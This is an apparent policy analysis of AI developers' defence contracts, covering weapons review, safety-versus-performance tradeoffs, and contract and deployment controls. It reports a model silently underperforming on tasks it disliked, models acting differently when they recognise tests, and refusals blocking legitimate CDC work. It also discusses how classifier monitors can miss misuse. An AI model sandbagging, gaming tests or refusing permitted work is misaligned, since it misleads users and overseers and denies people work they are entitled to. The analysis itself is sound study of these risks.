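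The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations, is currently the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking Michael's place. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A working group advises on which weapons need the review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists lawyers, testers and the department's AI office among the group's members.

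The exemptions are wide. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming weapons do not need the review, so Michael's laser against a drone swarm would probably be exempt. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text extended this exemption to systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

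The model in the worked example does too, as long as a person approves each target. The model only nominates targets, and the missile that follows may be conventional. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a smaller update to the existing definitions. The CSIS position looks right for large-scale targeting, because a model that nominates thousands of sites can affect who dies more than any single missile does. However, it would also give three very busy officials a lot of software to review.

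It is hard to know how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a department official declined to say whether that had changed. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The review may have deterred people from proposing such weapons, or they may have used the exemptions, but the public evidence does not show which.

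The directive is also due for an update under the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which gave the department 90 days and required yearly reviews afterwards. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth that a quick rewrite put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would limit the harm if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

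*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review into law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the department. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive both the directive and MIL-STD-882E at present, but it could not waive a review required by law.

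### Where general-purpose models strain the method

MIL-STD-882E assumes that engineers know what a system is for, because they find hazards by studying its intended use. This works for a missile, but under an any-lawful-use clause, staff may use a model to format memos one week and rank targets the next, and nobody will have listed the hazards of ranking targets. The best remedy is to accept the risks of each use separately and list the covered uses on the acceptance form. The standard allows several acceptances for one system.

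Each acceptance also applies to a particular configuration. If the department does adopt every new model within 30 days of release, a single use could need a new assessment about a dozen times a year. Officials would probably rely on the old acceptance for a model that nobody has assessed.

Probabilities are harder to estimate. The calculation for 10,000 nominations treated each one as independent, but a model that mistakes one field hospital for a command post will probably make the same mistake with the next, so the errors could all occur in one week of one campaign. An enemy can also search for disguises that fool the model. An error rate measured in one region may therefore be badly wrong in another, and a developer should describe the conditions in which it measured the rate.

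Testing is less reliable for AI models than for hardware. A fuse works the same way on a test range as in battle, but AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Realistic test prompts reduce this problem but probably don't eliminate it. Records from actual use are therefore more valuable, and the standard requires a new acceptance when they show that a risk is higher than previously thought. The developer usually can't see those records, so it has to negotiate for reports of failures.

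The method doesn't apply to some objections. It covers only accidents, defined as unintentional harm and measured in deaths, injuries, damage and money. Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons can be described fairly well in these terms, but objections to mass surveillance can't, because a surveillance system that works perfectly causes no accident.

Official guidance from 2026 does little to adapt the method. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules are good, but they cover only code that AI writes and don't address models that pick targets.

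A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September may be a better guide to where the department is heading. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and they may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

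Much of this is reasonable, and an official who blocks a defence against drones should explain why. The memorandum applies only to counter-drone systems. If the department extended it to frontier models, the hardest question would be whether a new version of a model counts as a material change. A developer that has trained an entirely new model should state in writing, before the official signs, that the model is a material change.

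## Trading safety features against performance in design

Engineers settle most of a risk before an official formally accepts it. A safer design usually means giving up something the customer wants, such as range, money or time. A safer AI model often refuses some legitimate work. In two well-documented cases, American nuclear weapons and the M16 rifle, the customer had to choose between performance and safety or reliability, and took years to change course.

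### Nuclear weapons

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Each bomb contained ordinary explosive, which squeezes the plutonium to start the nuclear reaction. It went off in two of the Palomares bombs and all four at Thule. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but the blasts scattered plutonium over farmland and ice.

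The US kept the bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground, and ended these flights in 1968. In March of that year Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation: one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the work on these limits to 1967, so Thule can't have been the only reason for them.

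In 1972 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, designed a system that could meet the accident limit. It puts the electrical parts that fire the warhead behind a barrier that keeps out stray current. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when the operator enters a code, and the other closes when the weapon moves as it would in a real flight. The design also includes a weak link, a part the warhead needs to fire, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire would therefore disable the warhead before the strong links failed. Tests and analysis suggested that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, the chance of both failing in an accident would be less than one in a million.

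The physicist Sidney Drell led a panel that reviewed the arsenal for Congress. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), called Sandia's design relatively simple and inexpensive. The first weapon to include it entered the stockpile in 1977, but by the start of 1990 only 52% of US warheads had it. An earlier presidential task group had found it "distressing" that engineers identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but the government didn't begin modifying weapons until 1984.

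The delay happened because the programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and gave priority to building new ones. Officials also kept the old weapons in service because replacements were on the way. The laboratories were under pressure to meet deadlines too. Stevens, who spent three decades in the field, recalls that Sandia treated delivery dates as absolute and, to his knowledge, never missed one.

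The worst case was probably the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert near runways. Its warhead lacked Sandia's design, and a fire during an engine-start drill could have spread plutonium or set off a nuclear explosion. In 1974, Sandia questioned the safety of the weapons on alert bombers. The Pentagon did not take the SRAM-A off alert until June 1990, after the concern had become public.

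Sandia's switches reduced weapon performance only slightly. Insensitive explosive, which resists fire and shock far better than the conventional kind, reduced it more. Conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind has to hit at 1,200 or more. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and is bulkier and heavier. In 1983 the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which builds the warheads, agreed to use it in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out.

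That same year the government chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, insensitive explosive would have forced the Navy to accept one of these:

- a modestly smaller yield for each warhead
- a range shorter by perhaps 10%
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

Officials reasonably thought at the time that the safety gain was almost insignificant, because the Navy handles these missiles in isolated places. But the Trident II carries its warheads in a ring around its third-stage motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it, the motor could explode and set off the warheads' explosive. A safer propellant in that stage would have shortened the range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4%.

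By 1990, better computers had let scientists simulate accidents in three dimensions, and they found that their older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was higher than anyone had believed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney insisted the W88 warhead was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards. He may well have been right about the standards, since none of them quantified the risk of scattering plutonium.

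Drell's panel wanted a review of whether to redesign the missile, but it did not call for scrapping the W88. It pointed out that the Navy could remove the loading hazard by putting each missile in its tube before attaching the warheads. It also wanted to change the burden of proof, so that in a dispute somebody would have to show that a weapon is safe, and a lack of evidence that it is unsafe would not be enough. This rule would help a developer a great deal, though a customer could fairly reply that nobody can prove safety to a one-in-a-million standard. The panel admitted that nobody could confirm the official limits for every contingency.

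The Navy deployed the W88 with conventional explosive anyway. For other weapons, the end of the Cold War resolved much of the problem. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved by 1995, partly because the government had retired older weapons. Technical argument alone did not persuade the customer. New calculations and publicity helped, and so did the end of the Cold War, which made missile range seem less important.

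The delay seems to have killed nobody. No American weapon spread plutonium in an accident between 1968 and the panel's report. But for years the public faced a risk that the government knew how to reduce. If one warhead's explosive had detonated, plutonium could have contaminated about 100 square kilometres, and the clean-up could have cost more than half a billion dollars.

### The M16 rifle

With the M16, the delay did harm soldiers. Its designers developed the rifle and cartridge together. Gas from the burning powder drives the mechanism that throws out the empty case and loads the next round, so a different powder can stop the rifle from working properly.

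The military wanted bullets to leave the barrel at 3,250 feet per second, give or take 40, with an average chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. DuPont's original powder could meet both requirements in batches picked for a small order, but not reliably across the 150 million rounds planned for fiscal year 1964, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968).

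In June 1963 a committee of the armed services unanimously refused to accept a slightly slower bullet, which was the obvious solution. In early 1964 the Army instead allowed slightly higher pressure for one order and tested other powders, including a "ball" powder from Olin Mathieson. The cartridge makers were pressing for a decision, and Olin could start loading its powder immediately, whereas DuPont needed eight weeks. The Army approved the ball powder that spring.

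The new powder made the rifle fire too fast. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* put the increase at about 150 rounds per minute, from 850 to 1,000, while the firearms writer Bartocci puts it at more than 200. The Army could have caught this early, but the U.S. Army review later found that its testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground had not measured the rate of fire when they tested the powders in 1964. In the same months, the manufacturer, Colt's, asked for and received waivers to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds per minute.

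In December 1965 the Army's project manager wrote that the effects of one approved powder were "directly related to an increased number of weapon malfunctions". An Air Force test confirmed the link in February 1966. In March, Colt's proposed a new buffer, the part that slows the mechanism. The project manager approved it in July, and the first rifles with the new part arrived in December 1966. By then the Army had been buying the ball powder for more than two and a half years.

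That same December the general in charge of Army equipment told the project manager to "come to grips" with the speed requirement. Someone finally calculated how the lower speed would affect range. The bullet loses about 4 feet per second with every yard it travels, so starting 50 feet per second slower reduces its effective range by 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5 yards, which the project manager rounded to 13. A bullet would hit as hard at 387 yards as it previously had at 400. The Army's ballistics laboratory confirmed this within four weeks.

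A slower bullet might not have allowed the Army to keep the original powder, since the project manager thought the cut might have to be as large as 100 feet per second. But even that cut would have shortened the range by only about 25 yards. The committee could have asked for this calculation in 1963. The Army took no recorded action for nine months even after it had the answer. By March 1968 the project manager considered the matter closed, because the new buffer did not work with DuPont's latest powder.

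Congress became involved because soldiers wrote home about their rifles and their parents passed the letters on, according to the journalist James Fallows, whose account Bunk excerpts. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord of Missouri began its inquiry in May 1967. By late August, after what Time called "repeated denials", the Pentagon had admitted that poor cleaning did not explain all the jams. It ordered changes to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. That October, the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) concluded that Army officials' failure to get the ammunition corrected "borders on criminal negligence", as quoted in *The AR-15 … the M-16*.

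The rifles also jammed for reasons other than the powder. According to HistoryNet, the early ones had unplated chambers that rusted in the humid climate, and troops received no cleaning instructions until mid-1967. So no one can say how many men died because of the powder. *23 May This Day in US Military History* recounts a letter, read out in the House in May 1967, in which a Marine blamed jammed rifles for almost all the American deaths in the battle for Hill 881. He could hardly have known that, but some soldiers surely did die holding a jammed rifle.

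The Army had approved the new buffer almost a year before the subcommittee started work. Test results were enough to change the rifle, though slowly, but the public admission came only after the letters and the hearings.

Two practical lessons for developers are to ask the customer, before the design is final, what it would lose by relaxing a requirement, and to test the whole system again after changing one part. For example, retraining a model to refuse less can affect answers unrelated to the original complaint.

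### Refusals in government models

Developers already trade safety features against performance for government customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said these models refuse less when working with classified material. The public version has to serve everyone, including people who lie about their jobs. An intelligence analyst on a classified network has already passed a background check and routinely reads about weapons and terrorist plots for work.

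The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention happened because the agency did not have a version like this. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

Anthropic says it fixed the problem by letting the agency use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise", which could mean retraining, looser filters or a change of terms. According to an email from that winter's negotiations with the Defense Department, the issue was "almost resolved", so the first repairs had not fully fixed it. The incident was small, but the government's lawyers later brought it up repeatedly in court.

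Their complaint was fair, even if this was a weak example of it. To someone in a hurry, a refusal is a lot like a jammed rifle. A tool that worked yesterday doesn't work today, perhaps because of how the user phrased the question. A commander can plan around a flat prohibition, but not around a tool that works nine times out of ten. And an outbreak or an attack is when people ask the questions that sound most alarming. Developers tend to count a refusal as safe, but it can be dangerous for this customer.

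The opposite complaint is that outsiders cannot see what a government version will refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution may not apply to the military versions, and Abiri suspects that these may have no published rules. His concern is reasonable, though a defence department fears buying a model trained to object on grounds of conscience.

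Deliberately doing poor work on a task without disclosing it is worse than openly refusing, because the user may act on the result instead of turning to a colleague or another tool. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work, without disclosing it, on tasks it had ethical doubts about.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The weapons laboratories and the military services both wanted to prevent accidental hydrogen bomb explosions, but they disagreed about how much range or money to give up for it. Some refusals by AI models also serve a goal the customer shares, such as when a model declines a task it would probably get wrong. Others block something the customer intends to do. The closest equivalent in a nuclear weapon is the code that prevents unauthorised use, but the government holds those codes, and no laboratory ever built a warhead that would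 refuse a valid order because the laboratory disapproved of the target.

The makers of warheads also had authority that AI companies lack. The Energy Department shared formal responsibility for the safety of the stockpile, so Sandia raised its concerns from inside the government. An AI company has only its contract and its freedom to stop working with the government.

Measurement is also harder. The Army could convert 50 feet per second into 13 yards, but no such formula exists for refusals, because the rate depends on who asks what. A developer and an agency can still test a sample of prompts. Suppose the agency supplies 1,000 realistic prompts and the commercial model refuses 40 of them. After the developer retrains it, it refuses five. On a separate set of 1,000 prompts from people posing as staff with harmful aims, the retrained model answers 30, up from 10. The two sides can then weigh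 35 fewer refusals on the first set against 20 more answers on the second, though these results hold only for those prompts and that version of the model.

AI developers can correct design mistakes much more easily than the government could with warheads. Refitting warheads took decades, while a company can retrain a model in weeks and replace every copy it hosts. The customer therefore has less excuse for tolerating a known fault. However, a bad change can also reach every user at once.

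### The developer's choices

A developer can train a separate model for the government. This suits a customer whose ordinary work looks suspicious from the outside, and it leaves the public version's protections unchanged. The developer can also test the separate model on the tasks its users do. However, each new release needs a second round of training and testing, which is hard to manage if the customer wants new models within 30 days. A separate model also doesn't help an agency that ends up with the ordinary one, as the disease agency did.

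Adjustable refusals may be better for civilian agencies. The developer keeps a single model and relaxes particular refusals for particular users, so that a virologist can ask about pathogens without also getting help with hacking. As with Sandia's strong links, the developer could require two independent signals, such as a verified account and a workspace that the agency has approved for that kind of work. Software outside the model should check both, because anyone can type "this user is authorised" and fool a model that relies on that text. The weakness is that people share accounts and exceptions accumulate. The contract should specify who may change the settings and at whose request.

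Whichever of these it chooses, the developer should train the model to refuse openly. The model should tell the user plainly that it won't do the task, or which part it has left out, and the customer's system should log this. Refusing openly barely reduces performance, and the government has as much reason to want it as the developer does. But it still leaves an officer without an answer they may need urgently, so the customer should also run realistic exercises beforehand and have another tool ready for whatever the model refuses.

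Silent refusals won't appear in a log. To find them, testers can give the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, where only one task in each pair is likely to trigger a refusal, and compare the quality of the work. The department knows what it will ask for, so it is better placed to write the tasks likely to trigger refusals. The developer can better explain why the quality differs.

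## Writing limits on use into the contract and the deployment

A model can only refuse what its developer trained it to recognise, and a customer who splits a forbidden job into ordinary-looking steps may never trigger a refusal. A developer that wants to rule out a particular use therefore needs more than training. It can restrict that use in the contract, and it can run the model on systems it controls, where it sees the prompts and can block some of them. In its work for the Defense Department, Anthropic had strong contractual restrictions but almost no control over the running model. OpenAI accepted weaker restrictions and kept much more control. Google reportedly settled for weak restrictions and weak control.

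### What each developer agreed to

None of these contracts is public in full. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the passages that the company considers relevant. Anthropic's two restrictions appear in the court record, mostly in the company's own declarations. Google's terms come from press reports that trace back to an article in The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the article relied on a single anonymous source. However, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* also cites a source who confirmed the central phrase, "all lawful use".

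| | Anthropic (before the break) | OpenAI (February and March 2026) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Court record | Extracts that OpenAI published | Press reports only |
| General permission | Whatever the usage policy does not forbid | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Limit on surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | A stated limit on domestic mass surveillance |
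| Limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | A stated limit on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight |
| Who interprets the limits | In practice the user, because Anthropic cannot see the use | The department, on what the law requires; OpenAI, on what its filters block | The department; Google has no veto |
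| If the law changes | The limits stay the same | The limits stay the same, according to OpenAI, but the text is less clear | The permission changes with the law |
| Developer's remedy | A contract claim, or withholding the next model | Blocking prompts, or ending the contract | None reported |

Anthropic's two restrictions are the simplest, and they don't depend on what the law allows. But neither has a public definition, and "mass" surveillance could mean surveillance of a thousand people or a hundred million. It is also unclear whom Anthropic could have sued for a breach. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the companies that agreed to the usage policy were the department's platform partners. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic's first claim would probably be against a distributor that had not chosen the use and that Anthropic needed for the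 rest of its government business.

Much less is known about the other signers. The Next Web reported that xAI signed without apparent restrictions. Urwin (2026), in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, describes the language of Google's deal as similar to the language in OpenAI's and xAI's deals, and in later deals with Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's text contains restrictions. OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, but the reports don't show whether any others received them.

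### How an any-lawful-use clause works

An ordinary software licence lists what the buyer may do, and the seller keeps the remaining rights. An any-lawful-use clause lets the buyer do anything that no law forbids, so the developer can object only to illegal uses. The department's own lawyers decide first whether a use is illegal, and often no one else does, because their opinions may be classified. A court could disagree with them, but only if someone with the right to sue found out about the use.

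The clause has advantages for the customer. Officers already train on the law of war and the rules for intelligence work, so they don't have to learn new rules for each company's model. Usage policies differ between suppliers, and a company can change its own at any time. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to extend the same permission to its contractors and subcontractors, which makes sense if they and department staff work together on the same system.

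What the clause permits also changes with the law. If Congress bans a kind of surveillance, the clause stops permitting it without renegotiation. A developer that trusts Congress to keep the law up to date could therefore be comfortable signing such a clause, but Anthropic thought surveillance law was already out of date.

### "Shall not" and "not intended for"

A developer that gets a restriction into the contract still has to choose the verb carefully. "The department shall not use the model for mass surveillance" is a promise, so if the department breaks it, the developer has a claim for breach and probably a reason to stop supplying the model.

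"The model is not intended for mass surveillance" only describes the product. Manufacturers put similar sentences on ladders and medicines, largely to protect themselves. A buyer who uses a ladder as a bridge and falls will have trouble blaming the manufacturer, but has not broken any promise to it. "Should not" is a little stronger, but it reads as advice, and a government lawyer would point out that the drafters could easily have written "shall not" if they wanted a ban.

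These weaker phrases give the developer little to enforce, but they can protect it from liability, and a cautious official may avoid a use that the contract describes as unintended.

Google's limits may be of this weaker kind. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Next Web described a deal with no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, while Urwin described stated limits on both. These accounts may conflict because one reporter counted a statement of intentions as a limit and the other did not.

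### Restrictions that borrow from the law

Most of the promises in OpenAI's contract depend on other rules. Under the February text, the department may use the system for all lawful purposes. The ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing when none of these requires it.

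Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, does not ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that passed the directive's senior review might be allowed to choose its own targets, and OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons would then let the model direct it. OpenAI's limit on high-stakes automated decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need a human's approval. The limit on domestic law enforcement makes an exception for whatever the Posse Comitatus Act (an 1878 law that restricts the army's role in policing) and other laws permit, so it is close to a promise to obey the law.

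The February wording on surveillance was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", a phrase to be interpreted in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the president's rules for intelligence agencies) and the department's directives. Almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, so "unconstrained" excludes very little. Officials could also argue that commercially available information isn't private.

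On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also recorded its understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. The amendment is a large improvement because it omits the word "mass", so it covers surveillance of even one person, and it mostly closes the gap for purchased data.

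The amendment still begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and it covers only intentional surveillance. The restriction to intentional surveillance is fairly reasonable, because an analyst studying foreign phones can't know every owner's nationality. But it makes a violation depend on what the analyst meant to do, which is hard for others to check. OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That affirmation may be the most useful protection, because checking which agency has an account is much easier than checking what an analyst intended. But it does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published.

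OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the weapons directive (25 January 2023) but not the statutes or the executive order, and a court might well read "applicable law" as the law in force when somebody uses the model. The president can replace an executive order without Congress, and the department can rewrite its own policy on human control. A developer that wants to freeze the rules should write "as in force on 27 February 2026", or the date of signing, after each rule the contract cites.

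OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is hard to accept for the wording on weapons, because the department could not have narrowed Anthropic's prohibition by rewriting a directive. OpenAI's argument is much better on who controls the software.

### When the customer's clause overrides the developer's policy

A developer can lose a restriction without agreeing to drop it if the government's standard clause takes priority over the developer's terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) spent most of 2026 writing such a clause.

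The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most demanding. Besides the licence for "any lawful Government purpose", it barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier did not have to retrain the model or change its weights, so it could apparently keep refusals that came from training, though not those that came from a usage policy. A less noticed paragraph let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the section containing the licence, which left room for them to negotiate a restriction.

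Industry objected, and GSA scaled back its proposed clause. The June version let the government use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

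GSA issued the current version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", essentially a policy that lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The government receives a licence to use the model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A developer should check the scope of that licence before anything else in the clause.

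The clause still overrides all of the contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that these include terms of service and the "click-wrap" terms that users accept by clicking a button. The clause therefore prevails over a usage policy that exists only on the developer's website wherever the two conflict. A developer that cares about a restriction should get it into the order itself, with the contracting officer's signature.

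Several other provisions affect control over the model:

- The government can suspend its use of the model at any time. In the June draft, it could do so only until the supplier had dealt with a performance problem.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or that makes the answers worse or more biased.
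- The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model.
- The system must give the government reasonable means of human oversight and intervention, as well as a record that it can audit. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this record is a summary of the steps the system logged, and that the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

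The government wants a warning when guardrails get weaker, even though its defence department has spent a year asking for fewer of them. These requests are compatible, because a customer that wants to choose its own safeguards has to know which ones it already has.

Israel's Project Nimbus contract seems to go much further. Under the 2021 deal, worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to their reports, the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if a use breaks their terms of service, and they face penalties if they try. Israeli officials reportedly worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to cut the country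 off. Both companies have denied evading any legal obligations.

A government at war has good reason not to let its databases depend on the outcome of a staff petition in California. But if the reports are accurate, the companies gave up their main remedy before they could know what Israel would use the service for. A developer that does this may be unable to enforce its acceptable-use policy, however good the policy is.

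### Who runs the model

Even a well-drafted restriction does little if nobody notices when the customer breaks it. Suing is also a poor remedy, because American courts generally award money when the government breaks a contract and don't order it to stop. If an agency breaks the contract by using the model to spy on someone, the developer has almost no losses of its own to claim. How a developer delivers its model can therefore matter more than the contract's wording.

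OpenAI delivers its model only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack" around it. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request. A developer can set them to flag or block a prompt. OpenAI says it retains full discretion over the stack and can update the classifiers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

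OpenAI also refuses to put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need this, so a cloud-only deployment rules them out. The argument is good for a missile that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but weaker for a drone with a working link, which could send pictures to a data centre and receive instructions. A model in the cloud could also choose targets for ordinary missiles.

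The filters also have limits, because a classifier reads the text of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. An analyst could ask "Which of these phones were at both addresses?" while tracking a bomb-maker or a journalist. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask what a request is for, which is a real advantage, but a small team can't read everything. The government also grants their clearances and can withdraw them, and secrecy rules restrict what they may tell colleagues without clearances. OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines is therefore too strong. It can probably catch careless violations and some persistent ones.

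Anthropic had much less. The district court found that its role in the department's systems ended when it handed Claude Gov to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, the model could not change by itself, and the department decided when to install the next one. The department could have repeatedly broken both restrictions without Anthropic knowing, though there is no evidence that it did.

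Under Google's reported arrangement, the company has safety settings and filters but must adjust them when the government asks. This lets the customer easily fix excessive refusals, such as the ones that frustrated the disease agency. But filters can't enforce a limit on a customer that can have them loosened. They mainly catch mistakes and misuse by individual employees, which the department presumably also wants to catch.

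Data protection rules can also make limits on use harder to enforce. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let the supplier's staff look at government data only when needed to run the service or respond to an incident. Under the final clause, according to Will, companies that provide hosting, support or security may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. These rules are sensible because they protect sensitive information such as tax records. But an agency could argue that reading its prompts to check whether it is following the limits is not part of performing the contract. A developer that wants to monitor for misuse should therefore have the contract list monitoring as one of its tasks.

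### Why control alarms the customer

A developer that can stop forbidden uses of its model can also stop permitted ones. In his memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also worried that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

This was wrong about Claude Gov. The government's lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a way to access deployed models. The department had also been comfortable with the arrangement before. While both restrictions were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records don't mention a supply chain risk from Anthropic before the day of Michael's memo.

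Michael's warning fits a service like OpenAI's much better. If a supplier can update its filters at any time, a prompt that worked on Monday may fail on Wednesday, and an officer may discover this at a critical moment. So the department blacklisted the company that could not interfere with its deployed model and signed with one that, by its own account, has far more power to interrupt the service.

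The most likely explanation is that the department cared less about whether a company could block certain uses than about whether it claimed a right to refuse them. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so officials could expect it to use its filters mostly to block uses that were already illegal. Michael's memo supports this explanation, since he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. The two companies' behaviour during the talks probably mattered too.

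OpenAI's position may not last, though. The president's June 2026 memorandum limits suppliers' power to disable or modify military systems, and it is hard to see how a supplier can comply while keeping full discretion over filters it updates itself.

A developer can learn about violations without being able to interrupt an operation. It could set its filters on combat systems to record suspicious prompts but never block them. It could also freeze the filters together with the model, so that the department tests both at once and knows that neither will change until the next version.

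Claude Gov already has a monitor that scores each prompt, so the contract could require the department to send Anthropic a monthly count of high scores in each category, without the prompts. If the counts would reveal too much about operations, a cleared Anthropic employee could read them on the department's premises, or the department could delay them by a few months. A high count would give Anthropic a reason to question the department, though it would not prove a violation.

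A late report can still help curb surveillance, which tends to go on for months or years, but it can't help once a weapon has killed the wrong people. A developer could therefore reasonably accept delayed reports on surveillance while insisting on firmer safeguards for weapons use, such as keeping its models off edge devices.

### Purchased location data under three contracts

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. Suppose the department's lawyers still take this view.

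Suppose someone has been photographing a naval base in Virginia. An analyst in a Navy security office has a purchased file with the locations of 20 million phones in the United States. She asks a model to find every phone that stopped near the fence on at least three of five dates, and to list where each one is kept overnight. The model returns 300 phones. One may belong to a spy, but the others belong to joggers, dog walkers and perhaps some people who protest outside the gate. The file contains no names, but a phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's address.

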